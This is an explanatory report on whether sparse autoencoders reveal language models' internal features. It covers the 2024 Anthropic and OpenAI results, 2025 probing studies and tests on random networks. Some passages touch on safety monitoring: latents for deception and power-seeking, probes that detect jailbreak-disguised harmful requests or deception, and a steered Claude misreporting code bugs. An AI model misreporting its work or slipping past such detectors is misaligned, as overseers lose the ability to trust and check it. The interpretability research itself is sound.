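# Do sparse autoencoders work? The dispute over a leading method for interpreting AI models

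## What a sparse autoencoder does and what Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units. If the method works, each unit stands for a concept that a person can name, such as Arabic script, a bug in a program or the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs belong to a field called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the field's aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. In May and June 2024, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published SAEs for their large commercial models. Results from 2025 led many researchers to doubt whether the units stood for the concepts they seemed to.

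### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation. The list marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use for practice, each activation has 768 numbers.

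Some activations consist of the outputs of neurons, one number each. Interpreting them neuron by neuron often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a well-known image model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

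The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a model represents concepts, called features, as directions in activation space, and it stores more features than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so the features interfere little as long as few are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports experiments on tiny networks, including one with five features and two dimensions. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was rarely active, such networks stored more features than they had dimensions, with some interference.

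Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons mix topics. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which it could not arise, and the neurons still mixed topics. They explain why with a small calculation, in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off and sees four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly there but has to guess among three tokens everywhere else, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron. The team gave up on building models with readable neurons and looked for a way to take apart the activations of ordinary models.

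### How the method works

An SAE takes an activation apart in two steps. The encoder turns the activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each unit of the SAE:

z = f(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and f is usually ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Most of the papers call the units "features", but this report calls them latents because "feature" is better kept for whatever the model itself represents. A latent is the SAE's estimate of a feature. There are normally far more latents than numbers in x.

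The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum. Each latent has a direction d in activation space, and c is a constant:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Training adjusts all of these quantities, over a very large sample of activations, to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents on every token, and the result would be no easier to read than the activation. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the directions need a fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction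 by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose an SAE has three latents with the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The activation can be written as 2d₃ or as 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂. Both codes rebuild it exactly, so both have zero squared error. But the strengths add up to 2.0 in the first code and 2.8 in the second, so the first has a smaller penalty and a lower loss, and training pushes the encoder towards it.

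Suppose instead that the model really had two features active at that point, d₁ for French and d₂ for legal language, because the token comes from a French contract. The loss for each description is unchanged, so "2 of d₃" still has the lowest. A person looking at the texts on which d₃ is active would label it "French legal text". That label would describe the texts accurately, but the model has no such feature. A real SAE also learns its directions, and if French and legal language occur together often enough in the training data, using one latent for the pair lowers the loss even when the model represents them separately.

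Finding directions and sparse codes together, from the data alone, is an old problem called dictionary learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) summarises the classical guarantee that only one dictionary fits the data, apart from relabelling and rescaling, if the codes are exactly sparse and the combinations of active directions are varied enough. The activations of real networks break these conditions because their features occur together, as French and law do in the example. Two SAEs trained separately on the same model may also arrive at different latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists several obstacles to consistent results, one of which is that most SAEs allow only positive strengths. A feature that runs both ways along a line therefore takes up two latents with nearly opposite directions, and such near-duplicates are a known barrier to recovering a unique dictionary.

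The penalty also has a milder side effect called shrinkage. If λ is 0.1, the loss in the example is lowest at 1.95 of d₃, not 2, because the small error adds less to the loss than the reduced penalty takes off. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty, so the loss is just the squared error. Its encoder uses a function called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This lets researchers set L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. TopK does not help with French contracts, though, because with k = 1, "2 of d₃" is the only code that rebuilds the activation exactly.

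### The one-layer study of 2023

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that still has the problem. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activations, and examined one with 4,096 latents closely. They preferred SAEs to more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because SAEs could handle that much data, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features in the activations that the model itself could not access.

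One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 98% when the latent was strongly active and only 25% when it was barely active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The team also trained a second model from a different random start and found a very similar latent in it (correlation 0.91).

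The team picked the Arabic latent because it was an easy case. For a fairer sample, a team member scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to its predictions.

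They also checked whether an SAE might only be picking up patterns in text, by randomly shuffling the trained model's weights and training an SAE on the shuffled version. It produced many latents for single words and others they could not interpret. They concluded that training had given the model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would, although a 2025 comparison with random networks was much less reassuring. They said they were agnostic about whether features are really in the model or are a convenient description after the fact.

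Larger dictionaries divided the same concept among more latents, which complicates the idea of a true list. The smallest dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The researchers call this feature splitting. They guessed that smaller dictionaries summarise some ideal, finer set, but the splitting did not show where that set would end.

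### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether these results would hold in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of latents that were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, was 2% in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

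The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on mentions of the bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. It also responded more weakly to other sights in San Francisco. The team then steered Claude by holding the latent at ten times its highest natural strength, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent was active on errors in code in three programming languages, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. Turning it up made Claude report an error in a correct program, while turning it down made Claude carry on as if a real bug were not there.

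Steering is stronger evidence than a neat set of example texts. The SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them next, so training did not build in any match between a label and the effect on the output. But steering shows only that the direction has an influence when researchers push on it very hard, not that the model uses the direction as a unit in ordinary operation. In the two-dimensional example, pushing on d₃ would very likely produce French legal text too.

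The team also found latents for deception, flattery, power-seeking and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues wrote that such latents were unsurprising in a model trained on countless stories about betrayal, and that their work did not show that any of them was useful for safety. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Rarer concepts needed bigger dictionaries, and the team estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require roughly a billion live latents. They thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding all of them with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

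About two weeks later, OpenAI published a paper in which Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents were dead, thanks mainly to better initial weights and an extra loss term that kept training dead latents. Without such measures, the figure could reach 90%. The team found scaling laws: the error fell smoothly and predictably as they added computing power or latents. Larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error. The error levelled off above zero. With 32 active latents, the published formula gives a floor of about 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. The team suggested that activations may contain noise or other kinds of structure that no sparse code of this type captures.

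Much of the paper is about how to judge an SAE, and it has four tests besides the reconstruction error.

- **Downstream loss** is how well the language model predicts text when it has to run on the reconstructed activations.
- **Probe loss** measures whether some single latent matches a concept that researchers expect to find. They used 61 labelled datasets for this.
- **Explainability** asks whether a simple pattern of words predicts when a latent is active, without also predicting activity where there is none.
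- **Ablation sparsity** is how few of the model's output tokens change when one latent is removed.

The scores generally improved as dictionaries grew. On the first test, the GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% by the measure then in common use, which compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from setting the activation to zero. Zeroing an activation harms the model so badly that almost any SAE scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE in place, which was 10% of what GPT-4 took. They also noted that many of the latents, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning when the team looked at random examples, and that the SAE was trained only on passages of 64 tokens, which may be too short for GPT-4's more interesting behaviour.

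### Hopes for a complete list

Reactions outside the two companies were more enthusiastic than the papers. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) wrote of "big advances" on the day Anthropic's paper came out. *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, a United Nations University blog post, presented the research as a step toward more trustworthy AI.

The field's largest hope predated the 2024 work. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by an Anthropic researcher, argues that safety would ideally rest on claims such as that a model will never lie. Testing cannot establish such a claim, because tests sample only some situations and the claim covers all of them. Olah suggested that if researchers had a complete list of a model's features, they might be able to go through it and check that none is dangerous, or find out when the dangerous ones become active. Researchers call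 this aim enumerative safety. Olah described the idea as vague and highly speculative.

The 2024 papers did not come close to enumerating all of a model's features. The list has to be complete because a missing feature may be the one that matters, and an SAE that lacks latents for two fifths of the London boroughs could easily lack one for a rare form of deception. Less ambitious uses, such as monitoring one known latent or searching for surprises, don't need a full list, but they still need latents that correspond to something real in the model.

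### The missing answer key

Nobody has a list of a large language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against. Bricken and colleagues could make that check in toy models where they had planted the features themselves, but for the real language model they trusted no metric more than human judgment. Templeton and colleagues listed "inability to evaluate" among their limitations. Early work therefore relied mostly on two substitutes, low reconstruction error and interpretable latents.

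Accurate reconstruction and readable latents can both mislead. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, by storing a direction for each possible activation, without discovering anything. Similarly, a clear pattern in the texts that activate a latent may not be a unit of the model. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, warned that SAEs may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. They trained their SAEs to preserve the model's output instead, which ties latents more closely to what the model does but doesn't establish which features are the true ones.

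Another approach was to build a standard for judging SAEs partly by hand. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses a narrow, well-understood task in which a model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Using labels for who plays which role, the researchers built a dictionary that approximated the model's activations with as few as three active features, and they could edit one role by swapping one feature. This approach only works for tasks where researchers already know how the model does the task.

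An easier test is to pick a concept that people can label and see whether an SAE helps detect it. The natural baseline, meaning the simpler method (or null case) that a new technique should outperform, is a linear probe. This is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen concept. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.0.

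The 2024 papers made such comparisons, but against weak baselines. Gao and colleagues compared single latents with single coordinates of the activation, whereas a linear probe can use all the coordinates at once. Templeton and colleagues built probes from the same few examples they used to find a latent. The resulting directions were uninterpretable and mostly useless for steering, but the team noted that this gave little evidence about how probes with more data would perform. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests and got a negative result.

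## Sparse autoencoders against simple classifiers in two 2025 studies

Unlike a linear probe, an SAE learns without labels, so it may have no latent for the concept researchers care about. With plenty of clean data, the linear probe should therefore perform better. In early 2025 two teams tested whether SAEs would outperform linear probes when the data were poor.

Researchers had a reason to expect probes to work better on a sparse autoencoder's latents than on raw activations. An activation in Gemma 2 9B, the open Google model that both teams used, has about 3,500 numbers, and a linear probe needs a weight for each of them. If there are only a few examples, many sets of weights fit them equally well. Some of those sets rely on spurious correlations, which are accidents of the data, such as one class of texts ending in a full stop more often than the other. If latents are real concepts, a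 probe that uses only a few of them has fewer weights to fit, so it should need less data and be less likely to rely on spurious correlations.

### A test on 113 datasets

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions. These range from easy ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one half of a text implies the other. The team ran each text through Gemma and took the activation on the last token, when the model has read the whole text. They then passed that activation through SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

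An SAE probe used only the latents that differed most between the two classes. The team gave each latent i a score:

sᵢ = | average of zᵢ over the "yes" examples − average of zᵢ over the "no" examples |

They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the highest scores and trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on how strongly those latents were active. They compared this with five baselines that could use the whole activation: an ordinary logistic regression (a linear probe), a logistic regression on the activation's main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour method, a method based on decision trees, and a small neural network. The linear probe was most often the best baseline.

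Besides standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples, there were four difficult ones:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% of the examples are a "yes".
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels are flipped.
- **Shifted test data:** the test texts differ in kind from the training texts, for instance because they are in another language. Researchers call such data out-of-distribution.

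Kantamneni and Engels reported encouraging first results in a blog post, "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" Across datasets and training sizes, SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. But these wins are useful only to someone who can tell in advance which method will do better.

For the full paper, the team designed a test called the "quiver of arrows" to take this into account. It simulates a person who tries several methods on validation data (examples held back from training) and uses whichever scores best. The team recorded how the chosen method performed on separate test data, first with only the baselines available and then with SAE probes added. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. The person would switch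 to the SAE probe and score 0.01 lower on the test data.

In standard conditions, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data, it chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but average performance did not improve meaningfully. For label noise and shifted test data, the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the quiver test needs validation data that resemble the test data. The SAE probe did worse on average.

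The quiver test may be slightly biased against SAEs, since each additional SAE probe is another chance to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. But the best SAE probes also trailed the baselines on average when the team compared them directly, so this bias does not explain the result. The team repeated every condition except shifted test data on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the main findings held.

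They also checked whether SAEs were improving by building probes from eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. They found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. Newer designs did have lower reconstruction error for the same sparsity, so *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post by Kantamneni and Engels, argues that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

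### How an apparent win shrank

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a dataset about biological weapons. They used each latent's highest strength across all tokens of the text, rather than its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a random selection of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

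But the baselines in that comparison still used only the last token. The Anthropic researchers had given their baseline the whole text by taking the highest value of each number in the activation across the text. This is a poor way to summarise activations, because a single number in an activation usually doesn't stand for a concept, so its maximum doesn't show whether a concept came up anywhere in the text, as the maximum of a latent does.

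Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a baseline that learns which tokens matter. It has two learned directions, q and v, and gives a text with activations x₁, x₂, … the score

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

The direction q determines how much weight each token gets, and v is the direction for the concept. With this baseline included, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Most of their apparent advantage had come from using the whole text, which doesn't require an SAE.

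### Why a good latent failed in French

In one of the datasets, the task is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, did this almost perfectly on English text, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the test texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any of the translations, and not active at all on the French one.

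So the description "mentions of living rooms" was too broad. The SAE's training may be the cause. In their first post, Kantamneni and Engels blamed the Gemma SAEs' mainly English training text, and they saw the same failure with a latent for "control group". Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent was active in several languages, so SAEs can find latents that work across languages.

The team also tested whether the probes failed because they included irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank eight latents per task by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the lowest-ranked. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it, and did not help on a third. The ranking was also not very reliable. In the living-room task, the latent ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, had the highest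 AUROC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.65.

### Finding mistakes in datasets

The results were more favourable to sparse autoencoders when people read the latents instead of only feeding them to a classifier. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on ungrammatical sentences but agreed only moderately well with the labels (AUROC 0.76). Many of the disagreements looked like labelling errors. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical.

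The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority answer as correct. By that standard, 25% of CoLA's labels were wrong. On the wrongly labelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, and both were much more accurate than logistic regression. The single latent probably did best because it cannot adjust to fit wrong labels. However, the three classifiers were about equally accurate on all the sentences together, so the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences, including the one about tobacco.

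Something similar happened with a dataset of texts written by humans and AI. A latent that separated the two fairly well responded mostly to punctuation, which led the team to notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. They later reached the same conclusion without an SAE, by running the logistic regression classifier over millions of tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. Kantamneni and Engels still thought SAEs made such problems easier to spot, partly because descriptions of the latents were already available online. They also expected the classifier method to miss a spurious pattern that was only the second or third most important in a dataset.

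### Detecting harmful requests

In the second study, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in March 2025, Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user was asking Gemma for something harmful. The studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team disguised some harmful requests with text meant to get past a model's safety training. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by quoting a harmful request and asking only how many words it contains. For the out-of-distribution test, they used 3,850 examples, with other datasets and other disguises.

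The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Fitting it took about 20 latents according to the post's summary, although the detailed results show most of the gap closing with five. The probes with more latents also did well on new examples of the same kind, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

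The published SAEs had not been trained on Gemma's own replies in conversations. To test whether this was why they did worse than the linear probe, the team trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked about as well.

The remaining gap could have arisen because a few latents are not enough for a probe, or because the SAE loses information. To separate these causes, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction x̂, which has as many numbers as the original activation x. On data like the training data, its AUROC was only about 0.002 lower than that of the probe trained on x. Out of distribution, it was 0.048 lower with the published SAE and 0.039 lower with one trained further on chat data. With the published SAE, the probe ranked about one pair of examples in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000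 for the original probe. The reconstruction had evidently lost some of the information that helped the probe with unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues suggested several reasons for the poor results of the probes on latents. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. They also found a flaw in their original reasoning. An SAE can have a clear latent for a spurious pattern, so limiting a probe to a few latents does not steer it towards the right ones.

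The team had already found such a latent. It responded to question marks, and it was one of the best at separating an early version of their data because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other differences in format before running the comparison. The linear probe benefited from that correction, so an SAE contributed in part to its near-perfect score. The team thought they could plausibly have found the problems another way with more time, but they weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

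### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. They would still use SAEs as one of their tools. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though they did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They planned to work instead on topics such as comparing models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They said they might return to SAE research if there was significant progress on the main problems.

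The probing experiment alone would not have been enough for this decision. The team also cited Wu and colleagues, who found that simple baselines steer models better than SAEs do, and Farrell and colleagues, who found SAEs less effective than baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons from a model. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deception.

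### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Several readers doubted that either study measured what SAEs are for. Demian Till, commenting on Kantamneni and Engels, imagined an ideal SAE with no reconstruction error and exactly one latent for each of the model's features. Such an SAE would be extremely valuable for working out how a model computes its answers, but Till thought it might still lose to the baselines, which can combine thousands of weak clues. The model may not represent the concept being classified as a direction at the layer the researchers chose, or at any layer. Or the concept may be a mixture of so many features that a probe limited to a few latents cannot capture it.

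Till also thought it unfair to use the same layer for every task, especially since the team had picked the layer on which the baselines did best. Someone replying in the thread agreed in principle but doubted that it would make much difference. The same person accepted that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering unknown features, but called them disappointing for anyone who had hoped for broader uses.

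A reader of the DeepMind post argued that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool once researchers know the concept and have clean labels. The reader added that the labels might mark harmful intent while the model uses a slightly different concept, which the reader called "schmarmful" intent. An SAE that correctly found the model's concept would still score worse than the probe. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, because the model's version of the concept should be the useful one for that task.

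Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a more general objection. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, Marks would not necessarily expect a probe on a few of them to perform much better on unfamiliar data. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and a failure counts against the usefulness of interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the latents and choose which ones the probe uses.

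Nanda replied that the decision rested on several failed applications, known defects such as missing features, and successes that were mostly niche or limited to discovery. Team members disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. But Nanda argued that if SAEs are supposed to be practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted a slightly lower score, but the size of the gap suggested that either the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts or harmful intent was not one of the model's concepts.

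Marks and Till are right that the win rates are weak evidence of how closely latents match a model's features, but their objections don't apply to all of the two teams' findings. Till's ideal SAE has no reconstruction error, so a linear probe on its reconstruction would score as well as one on the original activation. With the real SAEs, the probe on the reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts. That gap reflects a defect in those SAEs, regardless of whether probes with few latents are a fair test.

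### A case where SAE probes did better

Later in 2025, SAE probes outperformed other probes in a test under commercial conditions. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system for finding names, addresses and other personal details in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the researchers trained their probes on artificial messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. The SAE probes found more of the personal details than the other probes, including probes that learned which tokens to attend to.

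Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it has a stake in the result, but its researchers wrote that the result surprised them. They suggested that the SAE probes may have succeeded because the test data differed more from the training data than in earlier studies, the SAE was smaller relative to the model's activations, and the task was to classify individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Language may also matter, because their SAE had learned from Japanese as well as English text, unlike the mainly English SAEs behind the living-room failure. In tests on artificial data, the SAE probes had no advantage when all the messages were in English. The probes could use all 32,768 latents, so their success doesn't support the original idea that a few latents would be enough.

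A small language model that the team had trained for the task did as well as the SAE probes when personal details had to be marked exactly, and better when partial matches counted. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes anyway. Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend, because once a model is running to supply the activations, adding another probe takes almost no extra compute. That advantage applies to ordinary linear probes too.

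## Similar scores on trained and random networks

Readable descriptions and accurate reconstructions are the usual evidence for SAE latents. Some researchers have tested whether this evidence shows anything about what a model has learned. They use a null test, which applies a method to a case where there is nothing for it to find. A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so if SAEs reveal what a model learned in training, they should give clearly worse results on this one.

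Bricken and colleagues ran this test on their one-layer model in 2023 and found the result reassuring. Researchers can now run the test on many models at once because language models can grade the latents.

### How a language model grades a latent

A large SAE has too many latents for people to interpret by hand. In auto-interpretability scoring, a language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a short description, such as "words for colours". A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are.

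Researchers set this second task in several ways. In simulation, the model predicts the latent's strength on every token. In detection, it identifies the passages on which the latent is active. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked by special characters and classifies the marks as correct or incorrect. For the description "words for colours" and the sentence "She wore a red coat", marks around "red" would be correct and marks around "coat" incorrect.

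A high score means the description predicts the latent's activity. The latent may still be unimportant to the model, or very simple. For example, a latent that responds only to the word "red" would score well because it is easy to describe.

### Random versions of Pythia

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the null test on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

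- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomised:** random numbers with the same mean and variance replace the contents of every weight matrix.
- **Re-randomised except for the embeddings:** the same, but the model keeps its trained table for turning tokens into vectors.
- **Untrained:** the model as it was before its first training step.
- **Control:** the trained model, with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

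The team picked 100 latents at random from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. Latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures showed broadly the same pattern.

The control keeps all the trained weights but does not give each token a consistent vector, and it scores poorly. The re-randomised model scores well without any trained weights, which suggests that the scores can be partly explained by its turning each token into the same vector every time. An SAE can find a latent for the word "red" in either a trained or a random model, and the description "the word red" would be correct in both.

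Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents differed in kind even though the scores were similar. For each latent, they measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it was lower and did not rise, so their latents responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, though, because the control had high entropy throughout even though its latents were meaningless.

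The researchers suggested two reasons why an SAE finds so much order in a random network. The first is that text is already sparse, and random layers preserve that sparsity. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z lists the strength of each, with most strengths zero. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are nonzero, so an SAE can still find them.

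The second reason is that random layers make their inputs sparser. When the team passed data through a small random network, SAEs could often rebuild the outputs with sparser codes than they used for the inputs. This happened with word vectors. Outputs from pure noise were also almost as sparse as outputs from data with planted features. The team left open which reason matters more in language models.

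### A narrower conclusion

In the first version of their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues concluded that SAEs may give only limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. For ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and revised the conclusion to focus on the metrics. They now argue that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations, but that SAEs trained on real models may still find them.

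The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. The entropy measure separated trained from random models, so the SAEs captured a difference that the scores did not reflect. The experiments also covered only one family of models.

The later version cites two earlier studies in which SAEs did better on trained models than on random ones. The first is Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer model. In the second, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on models that play chess, where latents can be checked against the known position of every piece. Latents from the trained model matched facts about the board much better than latents from a random one. A latent for a single token can earn a high fuzzing score but carries little information about where the pieces are, which may be why the chess test distinguished the trained model from the random one.

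### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced randomness into the SAE instead of the model. They began with artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0, so they could in principle have matched the list exactly.

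When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs recovered almost none of them, although their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. The others could reconstruct well without the true features because, with 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 comes fairly close to almost any activation.

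In a more realistic test, the most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. In data like these, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all activity, so an SAE can miss most features without lowering its reconstruction score much.

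For real activations, from Gemma 2 2B, there is no answer key. The team therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn less:

- **Frozen Decoder:** every latent keeps a random direction. The SAE learns only when to use it.
- **Frozen Encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to. The SAE learns the thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

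The abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The interpretability and editing scores belong to the Soft-Frozen Decoder and the probing score to the Frozen Decoder. No single baseline did that well on everything, as the results for one common design, BatchTopK, show:

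| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test swaps latent strengths between words. After a successful swap from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

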